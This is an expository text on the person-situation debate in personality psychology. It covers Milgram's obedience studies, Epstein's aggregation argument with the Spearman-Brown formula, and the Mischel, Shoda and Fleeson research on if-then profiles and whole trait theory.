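Situationists had compared the trait correlations with an ideal of near-perfect prediction. In 1983 Funder and Daniel Ozer put the effects of situations on the same scale, using some of the most famous experiments in social psychology.

The best known is Stanley Milgram's, which he began at Yale University in the early 1960s. Milgram told volunteers that they were taking part in a study of learning. Each volunteer played the teacher, and had to give an electric shock to a learner in another room for every wrong answer, raising the voltage each time. The learner was an actor and the shocks were not real. In the fifth version of the experiment, the learner was screaming and demanding to be let out by 270 volts. Whenever a volunteer hesitated, the experimenter told him to go on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 80 per cent continued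 to at least 270 volts and 65 per cent to the maximum of 450. (Historians have since found discrepancies between Milgram's public accounts and how he actually ran the sessions.)

Milgram ran many versions. In some he brought the learner closer to the volunteer, and in others he had the experimenter leave and give his orders by telephone. Both changes made people less obedient. Funder and Ozer went back to the data from this and other experiments and calculated how strongly the feature that the experimenter had varied correlated with what people did. The chapter from W. W. Norton gives these results, here without their plus and minus signs:

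| What the experimenter varied | What people did | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment for telling someone that a dull task was fun | Changed their own opinion of the task | .36 |
| Whether passers-by were in a hurry | Helped a man slumped in a doorway | .39 |
| Number of other bystanders | Helped in an emergency | .38 |
| How isolated the learner was | Obeyed Milgram's experimenter | .42 |
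| How near the experimenter was | Obeyed Milgram's experimenter | .36 |

If a correlation of .40 is too small to matter, then so are the effects in some of the most famous demonstrations of the power of the situation. A later review of social psychology found that the typical effect of a situation was even smaller, at .21, with about two thirds of effects between .06 and .36.

This is a fair reply to anyone who dismissed traits because of the size of a correlation. An open letter published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) goes further, citing Funder and Ozer for the claim that traits and situations predict behaviour about equally well. A handful of experiments cannot establish that, because the correlation depends on which situations the experimenter chooses to compare.

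Milgram's own work contains an example. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders once the shocks had reached 150 volts, and the volunteers stopped there or one step later. Nobody went to 450 volts, compared with 65 per cent in the fifth version. For two groups of equal size, in which shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ obey and the average share is *p̄*, the correlation is

*r* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) / [2√(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*))]

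which here comes to .65/.94, or .69. A psychologist who wanted situations to look powerful could have reported this comparison, and one who wanted them to look weak could have compared two nearly identical laboratories. Trait correlations are similarly flexible, since they rise when a researcher studies a more varied group of people.

The correlation of .42 describes how much obedience changed as Milgram moved the learner. It also doesn't capture what most people find disturbing about the experiment, which is that about two thirds of ordinary volunteers went to 450 volts, because a correlation ignores overall levels. At the same time, 35 per cent of the volunteers refused in the situation that supposedly made everyone obey. Funder complains in *Contrary to Belief, Not Everyone Will Blindly Follow Orders* that people still misunderstand what Milgram's studies showed about the power of the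 situation.

Experiments can also show that a situation matters, but their design makes the effects of traits hard to detect. As Krahé explains, an experimenter assigns people to conditions at random so that their personal differences cancel out, then compares the conditions. If the conditions don't differ, the experimenter usually concludes that the manipulation was too weak, and seldom that people were acting from stable dispositions.

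Funder and Ozer have since become more cautious about large correlations. In the abstract of *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (2019), they write that an effect of .40 or more is probably "a gross overestimate" that will rarely hold up in a large sample or a replication. That caution applies to the classic experiments as much as to trait research, since many of those experiments used only a few dozen people per condition. It also suggests that Mischel's original range of .20 to .30 is a sound summary of how well a questionnaire predicts a single act.

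### Do traits predict how lives turn out?

Outside a laboratory, most people care less about a single act than about whether a marriage will last or an employee will do well. Funder cites reviews from 2006 and 2007 which concluded that traits predict such outcomes. For the 2007 review, Brent Roberts and colleagues gathered studies that had measured people's traits and then followed those people for years. Traits predicted early death, divorce and success at work about as well as social class and intelligence did.

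Most of the correlations were below .30, and those for early death were below .10, so this evidence does not refute Mischel's ceiling. It shows that correlations well under the ceiling can matter to a life insurer or a health service, which deals with thousands of people and can benefit from knowing about slight differences in risk. A correlation of .10 is of almost no help in predicting how long one person will live.

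Many psychological findings have failed to replicate, so in 2019 Christopher Soto checked whether these links do. He retested 78 published associations between life outcomes and the Big Five traits (extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness) in large new samples. About 87 per cent were statistically significant in the expected direction, and the new effects were typically 77 per cent as strong as the original ones. This is a very good record for psychology. But most of his participants described both their traits and their lives in the same survey, and Mischel had deliberately excluded comparisons between questionnaires from his personality coefficient. The studies that followed people for years are better evidence on that point.

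A long career or marriage is also the sum of thousands of separate acts. A trait can predict how it turns out while predicting any one of those acts quite poorly, so both sides could accept these results. The results also don't show whether a conscientious person is conscientious everywhere, because someone who is careful only at work might do just as well in a career as someone who is also careful at home.

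### Harman and Doris on local traits

Around 2000, the philosophers Gilbert Harman and John Doris revived the situationist case and used it against the tradition in ethics, going back to Aristotle, that makes virtues such as courage and compassion central to morality. They argued that most people do not have such virtues, at least if having a virtue means showing it reliably in very different situations. In their view, people have local traits restricted to narrow circumstances, such as being temperate when eating at home.

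The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the experiments they relied on. Besides Milgram's, these included a 1972 study in which some people found a dime in the coin slot of a telephone box just before someone nearby dropped a pile of papers. Of those who found a dime, 88 per cent helped pick up the papers, compared with 4 per cent of those who did not. Attempts to replicate this result ran into problems, although other studies also find that people in a good mood help more. In another experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries of pain from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing.

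Harman and Doris were struck by how trivial the causes were. A compassionate person might have good reasons not to help in some situations, but the lack of a dime is not one of them. They did not claim that nobody is virtuous, and Doris accepted that a few people might be, though Harman sometimes went further and suggested there may be no such thing as character.

Their experiments support only part of this. Each volunteer took part in only one condition, so the results can't be used to calculate cross-situational consistency, which depends on whether people keep their rank order from one situation to another. Krahé similarly points out that consistency researchers have often drawn conclusions about individuals from group averages. But Doris uses a stricter standard, by which one condition can be enough. If 93 per cent of people sitting with an idle stranger did nothing while a woman cried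 out in pain, then at least in that laboratory they lacked compassion strong enough to make them help despite the stranger's presence.

Some critics doubt that the laboratory is a good place to study whether people help. Philpot and colleagues studied 219 security-camera recordings of aggressive incidents on streets in the Netherlands, South Africa and Britain, and found that at least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of them. This is good news for victims, but it gives less support to the view that virtue is common, because on average fewer than four of about sixteen bystanders intervened. Some of the others may have seen that someone was already helping.

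Other critics accept the experiments but interpret them differently. Milgram's volunteers may have been compassionate people whose sense of duty to the experimenter outweighed their compassion. This is hard to rule out, but compassion that gives way to a stranger's instructions is not quite what Aristotle meant by a virtue. Many defenders of virtue ethics reply more simply that virtue is rare, as Plato and Aristotle also thought, and that a moral ideal is still an ideal even if few people live up to it. This reply preserves the ethical theory but concedes most of what Harman and Doris said about psychology.

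Rachana Kamtekar questions how one should judge consistency. Someone's behaviour may look erratic to an observer but make sense given the person's own goals and values. This is close to Mischel's view, and to the case of Jonas, whose copying and respect for other people's money are consistent from his point of view.

If people have only local traits, it is unclear how much those traits explain. Funder gives the example of Mary, who is dominant at work but not at home, where she gives way to her husband over dinner but not over money. One can keep dividing her dominance into narrower traits, and each will predict its own behaviour better than the last. But saying that Mary dominates business meetings because she is dominant in business meetings explains nothing. A broad trait at least allows risky predictions, such as that a man with many friends will also like loud music.

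The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver think that many people in these experiments were confused and afraid of embarrassing themselves. Rushing next door is awkward when the other person in the room seems unconcerned, and so is telling a scientist that his experiment is wrong. Fear of embarrassment is a broad disposition, though not a virtue, and it could produce both failures in the same person. Neither experiment could show whether it does, because nobody who heard the woman cry out was also asked to give the shocks.

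## Does averaging over many occasions bring the trait back?

Many of the correlations behind Mischel's ceiling of .30 concerned a single act or one short test. A pupil may get one sum wrong because she misread a digit, so a teacher who wants to judge her arithmetic sets twenty sums and adds up the marks. In 1979 the psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that his colleagues should likewise measure behaviour over many occasions.

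### Epstein's daily records

Epstein reported four studies. In most of them, students recorded their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks. Some of the records, such as whether a student had come to class late, left little room for judgement. To measure stability, Epstein compared people's scores on odd days with their scores on even days. He began with one day of each kind and then averaged over more and more days.

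Textbooks usually report that measures from two single days seldom correlated above .30, while averages over about two weeks often correlated above .80. The increase appeared in self-ratings, ratings by others and behaviour that needed no rating. Personality questionnaires also predicted behaviour better when Epstein averaged the behaviour over enough days.

In the abstract of a paper on aggregation, Epstein gives two reasons why a single act is a poor measure of a trait. It is too unreliable, because a headache or a bad night can change what someone does, and too narrow, because it belongs to one situation. Averaging over repeated observations of the same situation removes the unreliability but not the narrowness. Much of the later argument was about which of these two problems Epstein had addressed.

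### How quickly does an average improve?

In 1910 Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for what happens when one adds up several imperfect measurements. Suppose a researcher observes a group of pupils in *k* situations, and the average correlation between any two of the situations is *r*. The reliability of each pupil's average is the correlation one would expect between it and an average over *k* other situations of the same sort:

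reliability = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

To derive the formula, we scale the scores from every situation to a variance of 1. The covariance between two situations, which is the average product of the pupils' distances from the two means, is then *r*. Next we add up each pupil's *k* scores. The variance of these totals is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*, because there are *k* scores with a variance of 1 and *k*(*k* − 1) pairings that contribute *r* each. Their covariance with totals from *k* other situations is *k*²*r*, because every situation in one set pairs with every situation in the other. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the formula.

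With an average correlation of .20, ten situations give

(10 × .20) / (1 + 9 × .20) = 2.0 / 2.8 = .71

and thirty give 6.0/6.8, or .88. So a set of weak correlations can produce a very reliable average.

The same reasoning shows how well an average predicts one act in one new situation. That correlation is *r*√*k* / √[1 + (*k* − 1)*r*], and it behaves quite differently:

| Situations averaged | Correlation with an equally large average | Correlation with one new act |
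| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | .20 | .20 |
| 5 | .56 | .33 |
| 10 | .71 | .38 |
| 30 | .88 | .42 |
| 100 | .96 | .44 |

The last column never rises above √*r*, here .45, however long the researcher watches. More observation keeps improving the estimate of a pupil's general level, but that level is only one of the things that affect what the pupil does next.

Mischel and Shoda accept the mathematics and note that psychologists had known since early in the twentieth century that an average over enough situations would be reliable as long as the correlations were above zero. Hartshorne and May's correlation of .23 implies a reliability of .75 for a set of ten honesty tests. The same data can therefore support both the doctrine of specificity and a fairly reliable overall honesty score.

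### Ten spelling tests or ten temptations?

Whether averaging brings the trait back depends on what one averages over. Suppose that 20 per cent of the variance in cheating comes from pupils' general levels of dishonesty, 40 per cent from each pupil's lasting reactions to particular situations, and 40 per cent from chance. Two acts in the same situation then correlate at .60, because they share both the general level and the particular reaction. Two acts in different situations correlate at only .20, because they share only the general level.

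If a researcher now averages over ten spelling tests, the variance due to chance falls from .40 to .04, and the total variance falls to .64. That average correlates .94 (.60/.64) with the average over ten more spelling tests, but only .31 (.20/.64) with an average over ten chances to take coins. Even an endless series of spelling tests could not raise the second correlation above .33 (.20/.60).

Watching one act in each of ten different situations gives the .71 in the table. This averages out pupils' reactions to particular situations as well as chance, so the result is closer to each pupil's general level.

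Epstein averaged over days, but a student's days are much alike, with the same lectures, room and friends. Epstein's high correlations may therefore have reflected temporal stability more than cross-situational consistency. Mischel had never denied that behaviour is stable when the situation recurs. A challenge to his view had to show that people keep their rank order when the situation changes.

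### Some of the people, some of the time

In 1974, Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen had proposed another way to defend traits. Friendliness may be an important part of how one person behaves and have little to do with how another does, although psychologists usually assume that every trait applies to everybody. If so, people of the second kind will lower the correlations for the whole group. Bem and Allen suggested asking people beforehand how much they vary from one situation to another, and expecting high correlations only among those who say they vary little.

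They tried this with 64 students at Stanford University. Among students who called themselves consistently friendly, different measures of friendliness correlated at about .57 on average, compared with .27 among those who said they varied. This was encouraging, but the measures included ratings by the students' parents and friends. Someone who rates a friend draws on months of acquaintance, and so has already averaged over many occasions.

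Later results were mixed. In *The Reliability and Validity of Bem and Allen's Measure of Cross-Situational Consistency*, Greaner and Penner (1982) asked the same people questions of this type twice. Their answers changed a lot, though their answers to another personality questionnaire were fairly stable. Questions with such unstable answers cannot reliably sort people into consistent and inconsistent. In 1984 Chaplin and Goldberg failed to replicate Bem and Allen's finding. Several other studies did find that people who call themselves consistent agree more with their acquaintances about what they are like. But these studies again compared ratings, so they don't show whether such people act more consistently.

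### Sixty-three students at Carleton College

Mischel and Philip Peake tested the proposal on behaviour. They chose conscientiousness and asked undergraduates at Carleton College in Minnesota which kinds of behaviour would show it. Observers then recorded what 63 students did in classrooms, dormitories and the library, and repeated the observations over the semester. The nineteen measures included attendance at lectures, punctuality with assignments and the tidiness of students' rooms.

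Mischel and Peake published the results in 1982. When they averaged repeated observations of the same behaviour, it was stable over time, as Epstein would have expected, with a mean correlation usually quoted as .65. But the mean correlation between different kinds of conscientious behaviour was .13, even after the same averaging. Students with tidy rooms were hardly more likely than others to hand in their work on time. The gap between .65 and .13 resembles the one between .94 and .31 in the invented example.

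Students who called themselves consistent did not do significantly better on this second measure. Mischel and Shoda add that Bem and Allen's own data show the same pattern.

Epstein answered in *The stability of confusion* (1983). The Spearman-Brown formula supports his side on an important point. Mischel and Peake had averaged over occasions and then compared one kind of behaviour with another, so each comparison still rested on two narrow measures. If one combines all nineteen, a mean correlation of .13 gives a reliability of

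(19 × .13) / (1 + 18 × .13) = 2.47 / 3.34 = .74

A student's overall conscientiousness score would therefore have been fairly dependable, and useful to someone choosing a flatmate or an assistant.

The choice of behaviours also affects the result, as it did at Newcomb's camp. Undergraduates thought a tidy room and regular lecture attendance both showed conscientiousness, but the two may reflect different traits.

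Epstein also had some evidence that people can partly tell which behaviours go together. In 1986 he and Teraspulsky took pairs of behaviours from Newcomb's study and the Carleton study and asked people to estimate how closely each pair went together over a month. The estimates correlated significantly with the connections the original researchers had found. But people could rank the pairs correctly and still overestimate how closely each pair went together.

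In 1995 Mischel and Shoda went back to the Carleton data to see whether the shape of each student's profile recurred, for example whether a student who was unusually careful in the library and unusually careless in the dormitory stayed that way. The average correlation between a student's earlier and later profiles was near .5 among students who saw themselves as consistent, and trivial among the rest. Mischel and Shoda concluded that people who call themselves consistent are right, and that psychologists had been looking for the wrong kind of consistency.

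This is a neat solution, but the new result is not wholly independent of Mischel and Peake's earlier finding that students who described themselves as consistent were more stable within situations. If a student behaves much as she did before in both the library and the dormitory, the shape of her profile will usually recur too. The reanalysis also relies on a single question about consistency, of the kind that Greaner and Penner found unreliable, although random errors in the answers would normally make a difference between the two groups harder to find.

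### Alarms at random moments

Both sides needed records of ordinary life that covered many situations. For *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, Diener and Larsen (1984) gave 42 University of Illinois students watches with alarms that went off at two random times a day for six weeks. At each alarm, the students rated how they felt at that moment and noted whether they were working or relaxing, alone or with others, and in a typical situation or a new one. They had to hand in their forms every day and completed 3,512 in total.

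A student's average mood in one three-week period predicted their average in the other very well, with correlations of .79 for positive feelings and .81 for negative ones. Some students may use high numbers more freely than others, which would raise these correlations, so Diener and Larsen measured how each student used the scale. Adjusting for this and for the wish to make a good impression lowered the correlations only to .76 and .77.

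Averages also tended to be consistent from one kind of situation to another, so students who were relatively cheerful at work were usually relatively cheerful at leisure. Single responses were rarely highly consistent. The consistency of the averages is better evidence for Epstein than his own comparison of odd and even days, because the situations differed. But the categories were very broad. "Work" might include a lecture, an essay and a shift in a café, so an average over moments of work already smooths out differences between many smaller situations.

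The study also concerned mainly feelings. Diener and Larsen gave a reason to expect feelings to be more consistent than actions, which is that the rewards for an action can differ between situations in ways particular to each person. This is close to Mischel's explanation of inconsistency, and it may partly explain why the Carleton students' conduct was less consistent than the Illinois students' moods.

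Bem and Allen's idea also gained some support. Students who were more consistent across one pair of situations, such as work and leisure, tended to be more consistent across the other pairs. People may therefore differ in how consistent they are, even if a single question measures this poorly.

### Everyone acts like an introvert sometimes

William Fleeson applied the same method, experience sampling, to behaviour. In three studies published in 2001, people reported several times a day for two or three weeks how they had just been acting. The questions used Big Five terms, so people might report how talkative or organised they had been during the past hour.

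The typical person showed nearly every level of every trait in ordinary life. Quiet people, for example, were sometimes talkative. Yet people's averages were almost perfectly stable from one part of the study to another, and so was the amount each person varied. People whose extraversion varied most also reacted most strongly to features of the situation that encourage extraverted behaviour, which suggests that some of the variation was a response to circumstances.

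The Spearman-Brown formula explains how such variable behaviour can have a stable average. If people's behaviour at two random moments correlates at only .30, their averages over two separate sets of 35 moments (each a week of five reports a day) correlate at .94.

One objection is that people might have stable averages because they lead stable lives. A waiter talks to strangers all evening and a night watchman talks to almost nobody, so their average talkativeness would differ even if they had identical personalities. Self-reports raise a second doubt, since people may mistake changes in their feelings for changes in how they act. Fleeson and a colleague later examined both objections by having observers rate people's behaviour in situations the researchers had arranged. People's averages still differed consistently, and the observers also saw large changes in each person's behaviour from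 one moment to the next.

### Whole trait theory

Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme developed these findings into whole trait theory, which they set out in 2015 and which has a descriptive part and an explanatory part. In the descriptive part, a trait is the whole distribution of a person's momentary states. A state is, for example, how extraverted someone is being during a particular hour, measured with the same words psychologists use for the trait.

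The invented figures below show how talkative two colleagues were in forty separate hours, from 1 (silent) to 7 (never stopped).

| Level of talkativeness | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nadia's hours | 2 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3.9 |
| Tom's hours | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 4 | 4.7 |

Tom is more talkative than Nadia, and he still will be next month if his distribution recurs. But if we compare one random hour from each of them, Tom will be ahead only 56 per cent of the time. They will be level 17 per cent of the time, and Nadia will be ahead the other 27 per cent. Someone who met each of them once could easily form the wrong impression.

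The explanatory part of the theory concerns why a person's level changes from one hour to the next. Fleeson and Jayawickreme borrow from Mischel's side and attribute the changes to people's goals, beliefs and interpretations of events. Nadia may talk a lot when she wants to win an argument and very little when she wants to finish a report. On this account, a trait is an outcome of many such processes, and a theory of personality needs both the distribution and the processes that produce it.

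A combined analysis of fifteen experience-sampling studies tested the descriptive part. Scores on Big Five questionnaires correlated with people's average behaviour at between .42 and .56, above the ceiling of .30 to .40 that Mischel and Nisbett had given. The same people usually filled in the questionnaires and reported the behaviour, so part of the agreement may reflect how they like to describe themselves. Even so, thousands of reports made soon after the event are harder to dismiss than a second questionnaire about what one is generally like.

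The truthfulness studies described earlier fit the same pattern, because questionnaire scores predicted people's averages much better than they predicted single occasions. For the explanatory part, McCabe and Fleeson reported in 2016 that people's goals at a given moment help explain how extraverted or conscientious they are being.

The descriptive part of the theory is secure partly because it claims so little, since any set of moments has a distribution and an average. Two of its claims could have been false: that the same person's distribution recurs, and that questionnaires predict it. Both seem to be true. The explanatory part claims more, but goals and interpretations are harder to observe than talking, so researchers mostly have to ask people what they were thinking. Some of the variation within a person may also need no psychological explanation, because part of it is error, as Funder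 points out.

### What can an average tell us?

The figures above support Fleeson's distinction between long-run trends and single moments. Suppose a teacher has observed how honest the pupils in a class are in thirty different situations, and that their scores follow a bell curve and correlate at .20 between situations. About 84 per cent of the pupils in the less honest half will also be in that half over the next thirty situations, but only about 64 per cent will be in that half in any one new situation.

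For many purposes, long-run behavior matters more than any single act. In a chapter published by W. W. Norton, Funder argues that when people call someone friendly or conscientious, they usually mean how that person acts in general. An employer who wants reliable staff will see thousands of their actions, and will care more about how often they meet deadlines overall than about the few they miss. Epstein was right on this point, and a critic who judged traits by how well they predict one act was using a standard that most people don't use.

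An average is harder to rely on when one act matters a great deal, such as whether a treasurer steals the club's savings. A good average record lowers the risk, but it may come entirely from situations where there was little to steal. Averaging over more of those situations wouldn't show how the treasurer behaves when there is a lot.

Mischel and Shoda compare a person's average behavior to climate. San Francisco is cooler and wetter than Los Angeles, which is useful to know when deciding where to live. But a meteorologist who studied only the averages would learn little about what makes the weather change, and could not predict whether it would rain on a particular day.

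Averaging over different situations also hides differences that are easy to predict, such as those between Jonas and Mira. Watching them in a hundred more situations of the same kinds would make them look even more alike, because it would show more precisely that their averages are the same.

Epstein himself warned that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and even make a measure less valid. But a psychologist studying the difference between Jonas and Mira also needs aggregation, because one spelling test and one unattended purse would reveal almost nothing about either pupil. To find out whether Jonas's profile is real, the psychologist has to observe him during many tests and around many unattended purses, average his behavior separately for each kind of situation, and then see whether the same pattern appears again.

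## Do people have stable if-then patterns?

Yuichi Shoda, Walter Mischel and Jack Wright made this kind of check at a residential summer camp and published the main results in 1994. Like Newcomb at his camp, they recorded the children's behaviour, and they also noted what had just happened to the child each time. They could then see whether the child reacted the same way to the same kind of event later in the summer.

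### Six weeks at camp

The camp was a treatment programme for children with behaviour problems, especially with aggression and self-control. The children were 7 to 13 years old and stayed for six weeks. According to Mischel and Shoda, observers watched each child for an average of 167 hours, or about four hours a day.

The researchers wanted to sort events by the features that mattered to the children, so they asked children and staff to describe certain campers and tell "everything about [child], so I will know him as well as you do". People often added conditions to their descriptions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The researchers looked for what these conditions had in common. Two distinctions stood out: whether the event was pleasant or unpleasant, and whether the other person was an adult or a child.

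They then chose five events that happened often and that an observer could easily recognise:

- A peer teased, provoked or threatened the child.
- An adult warned the child.
- An adult punished the child with a "time out", which meant missing the group's activity for a while.
- A peer approached the child in a friendly way.
- An adult praised the child.

After each event, the observers recorded the child's response, such as verbal aggression, whining, compliance or prosocial (friendly or helpful) talk. The children's rank order again changed a good deal between situations. Mischel reports that a child's aggression in one type of situation did not strongly predict his aggression in another.

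### Removing what is normal for everyone

Nearly all children are more aggressive when someone teases them than when someone praises them. If the researchers had used raw counts, most children would have had a similar profile that recurred all summer, and it would have said nothing about any particular child. So they converted each child's rate of a behaviour into a standard score:

*z* = (child's rate − average rate in that situation) / standard deviation in that situation

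The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, is roughly how far a typical child is from the average. A score of 0 means the child is as aggressive as the average camper in that situation, and +1 means one standard deviation more aggressive.

The invented figures below are for a camper called Leo. The rates show how often verbal aggression followed each event.

| Event | Camp average | Standard deviation | Leo's rate | Leo's standard score |
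| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer teases | 40% | 20 | 60% | +1.0 |
| Adult warns | 20% | 20 | 10% | −0.5 |
| Adult punishes | 30% | 20 | 30% | 0 |
| Peer approaches | 6% | 4 | 16% | +2.5 |
| Adult praises | 4% | 8 | 8% | +0.5 |

Leo is most aggressive when a peer teases him, but so is the average camper. He is unusual because he also snaps at children who come over to play. He does so 16 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when he is teased, but hardly anyone else reacts that way.

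The researchers tested whether such a profile recurred by dividing each child's encounters into two sets, calculating a profile from each, and correlating the two profiles. Suppose Leo's scores in the second set, in the same order, are +0.5, 0, −0.5, +1.5 and 0. He is a little less aggressive overall in this set, but his profile has much the same shape, and the correlation is .92.

### Child 9 and Child 28

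Mischel and Shoda print the profiles of two real campers. Child 9 was far more verbally aggressive than other children when an adult warned him, with a standard score above 2, but slightly less aggressive than average when a peer approached him in a friendly way. His two profiles correlated at .89. Child 28 was most aggressive, relative to the others, when a peer approached him in a friendly way, and was not especially aggressive when an adult warned him. His two profiles correlated at .49. (The researchers identify them only by number, and "him" is a guess.)

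The two children were similar in overall verbal aggressiveness, according to Macmillan's *Situation-specific profiles of verbal aggression for two children*, a textbook figure based on the study. Like Jonas and Mira, they differed mainly in the shape of their profiles. A counsellor who knew those profiles would have taken care when warning Child 9 and watched Child 28 when other children invited him to play.

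The researchers calculated the same correlation for every child and averaged the results for each behaviour. They then repeated the analysis with only the three unpleasant events:

| Behaviour | Mean correlation, all five events | Mean correlation, three unpleasant events |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbal aggression | .47 | .48 |
| Compliance | .41 | .45 |
| Whining | .28 | .08 |
| Prosocial talk | .19 | .20 |
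| Physical aggression | – | .32 |

The averages for all five events were statistically significant, though the average for prosocial talk was significant only at the weaker .05 level. There is no figure for physical aggression after an adult's praise because only one child reacted that way all summer.

Mischel and Shoda consider this strong evidence against treating variation as error, because the averages would be about zero if each child had a single level of each behaviour and the rest were chance.

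Verbal aggression and compliance had profiles just as stable when the analysis covered only the three unpleasant events (teasing, warning and punishment), so children also differed reliably in which kind of unpleasantness provoked them. This rules out the simpler explanation that some children merely react badly to friendliness and others to hostility, a difference that a single further trait could describe. For whining and prosocial talk, the corresponding averages could easily have been due to chance.

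### How much can five points show?

A correlation over five points is very noisy. If two profiles were unrelated and their scores followed a bell curve, the correlation would still reach .49 about one time in five, so Child 28's correlation could easily be luck. Child 9's correlation of .89 is stronger evidence, because chance would produce one that high only about one time in fifty, but the researchers presumably chose him because his profile was so clear. With only three points, as in the analysis of unpleasant events, one unrelated pair in seven would correlate above .90.

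A few incidents can also change the result. Suppose Leo's second profile includes fifty friendly approaches and six of them led to an outburst, which is the 12 per cent behind his score of +1.5. If only three had led to an outburst, his score would have been 0, and the correlation between his two profiles would have been .31 instead of .92.

Averaging over children solves this problem for the group. Chance correlations over five points have a standard deviation of .50, so the average for fifty children would have a standard deviation of about .07. An average of .47 would be nearly seven times that. The camp results are therefore good evidence that stable patterns exist, but we can't infer much from them about any one child's pattern.

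I think the assumption that a single trait would produce an average of exactly zero is more doubtful. With the averages and standard deviations in Leo's table, a camper who is never verbally aggressive would have standard scores of −2.0, −1.0, −1.5, −1.5 and −0.5. This uneven profile will recur almost perfectly, although the camper shows no verbal aggression in any situation. More generally, if aggressiveness shows more clearly in some situations than in others, children who are high or low in it will have profiles with a stable shape. This may explain part of the .47.

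A single level of aggressiveness can't easily explain Child 9, however. It could put him further above average in one situation than in another, but not well above average when an adult warned him and below average when a peer approached him. Either that pattern is real or it appeared twice by chance.

The pattern may also depend on the people around the child. The campers spent both halves of the summer with the same peers and counsellors. Perhaps Child 28 had good reason to dislike the boys who kept inviting him to play, or one counsellor's warnings were unusually humiliating. The observers would still have recorded these events as "peer approaches" or "adult warns". In that case, the profile would be stable at camp but might vanish at school.

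Patterns may also be easier to detect at a camp for aggressive children than in an ordinary school, because there is plenty of aggression to study and the children differ widely. But the campers were in treatment. If the treatment was working, some of their patterns would have changed over the six weeks, and the correlations would understate how stable such patterns usually are.

The differences between behaviours are harder to interpret. The average correlation for verbal aggression was more than twice that for prosocial talk. Children may differ more in what angers them than in what makes them friendly. But the behaviours may also differ in how often they occurred or how easy they were to record, and either could affect the correlations.

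### Twins, diaries and actors

Other psychologists looked for person-by-situation profiles in adults. In the 1960s, Norman Endler and J. McVicker Hunt used questionnaires to ask people how they would react to various situations, and found that the situations that drew the strongest reactions varied from person to person. But the participants were reporting how they would react to imagined events.

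In *Genetic and environmental influences on Person x Situation profiles* (2006), Borkenau, Riemann and colleagues had 168 pairs of identical twins and 132 pairs of fraternal twins carry out fifteen tasks. They recruited 120 judges, who never met the twins in person, to observe them. For each task, four judges observed one twin from every pair, and another four observed the other twin. Each judge saw only one task, so they could not have carried an impression of someone from one task to the next.

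This arrangement lets one twin serve as a kind of second measurement of the other. If the ups and downs in a person's profile are due to chance, they should not resemble those in the twin's profile. If identical twins' profiles are more alike than fraternal twins' profiles, genes probably contribute to the pattern. Borkenau and colleagues concluded that both genes and environments influenced the profiles. The twins also did the same standard tasks, which helps with the objection about Child 28's companions. But a resemblance between twins does not show that either twin would react the same way a year later.

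Marc Fournier and colleagues (2008) asked adults to record their everyday encounters with other people for about three weeks, and sorted the encounters by how agreeable and how dominant the other person had seemed. People differed reliably both in their average behaviour and in how their behaviour changed with the kind of person they were dealing with. Someone might, for example, quarrel mainly with people who tried to take charge. The weakness of this method is that participants described both the other person and their own reaction.

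In a laboratory study, Sointu Leikas and colleagues (2012) had participants interact with trained actors who behaved in a dominant, submissive, agreeable or quarrelsome way, and coded the participants' reactions from video. They found both consistent differences between people across the four kinds of partner and individual patterns of reaction to them. The balance between the two depended on which of the participants' behaviours was measured. This agrees with the camp study, where verbal aggression and prosocial talk gave very different results.

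### Measuring reactions in daily life

Recent studies usually describe an if-then pattern as a slope. A participant repeatedly reports how they are behaving or feeling and what the situation is like, and the researcher fits a line for each person:

behaviour = *a* + *b* × (feature of the situation) + error

Here *a* is the person's typical level and *b*, which psychologists call a contingency, is how strongly they react to the feature. Nadia, for example, may become much more talkative as a situation becomes more sociable, while Tom talks roughly the same amount everywhere. Many psychologists describe situations using eight features called DIAMONDS: duty, intellect, adversity, mating, positivity, negativity, deception and sociality.

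Slopes are harder to measure than averages. The error variance of Nadia's slope is approximately

σ² / (*n* × *V*)

where σ² is the variance of her behaviour around the line, *n* is the number of reports, and *V* is the variance of the feature across her situations. If she spends the whole study in similarly sociable places, *V* is close to zero and hardly any number of reports will reveal how she reacts to sociability.

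Five experience-sampling studies, with 952 participants and 32,052 reports in all, examined how people's Big Five states varied with the DIAMONDS features of their situations. With about 34 reports per person, individual people's slopes had an average reliability of .47. That many reports would be enough to measure a person's average state very reliably. By the Spearman-Brown formula, raising the slopes' reliability to .80 would take about four and a half times as many reports, or five a day for a month.

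The slopes also changed over time. Their short-term stability was .43 after correction for measurement error, so the shifts reflect real changes in how strongly people reacted relative to one another. If both sets of slopes have a reliability of .47, the observed correlation between them would be only about .20 (.43 × .47). Fleeson's participants, in contrast, had almost perfectly stable averages.

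Some of the reactions formed groups, such as one linking positive states to problems in a situation and another linking positive states to rewards. So people may differ in a few broad kinds of reactivity, which would fit a trait psychologist's view. But these reactions were only weakly and inconsistently related to scores on ordinary trait questionnaires.

Kuper, von Garrel and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Four Types of Person × Situation Interactions*, presented people with the same situations. One sample of 622 people saw 62 pictures, and another of 818 people saw 62 videos filmed from a first-person perspective. They rated the situations and the states they would be in. The researchers then compared four things that psychologists often lump together as "interaction":

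- The total extent to which people reacted differently to the same pictures or videos was large.
- People differed considerably in how strongly their states depended on a feature such as adversity.
- A trait predicted states better in some situations than in others, but these differences were smaller.
- Particular traits combined with particular features to a very small extent. An example would be neurotic people reacting more strongly than others to adversity.

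People's reactions differ a great deal, but a Big Five questionnaire barely helps to predict who will react to what, so a psychologist who wants to know a person's pattern has to observe it. Some of this variation may also be temporary, because a person who dislikes a picture of a crowded bar today might like it after a better night's sleep.

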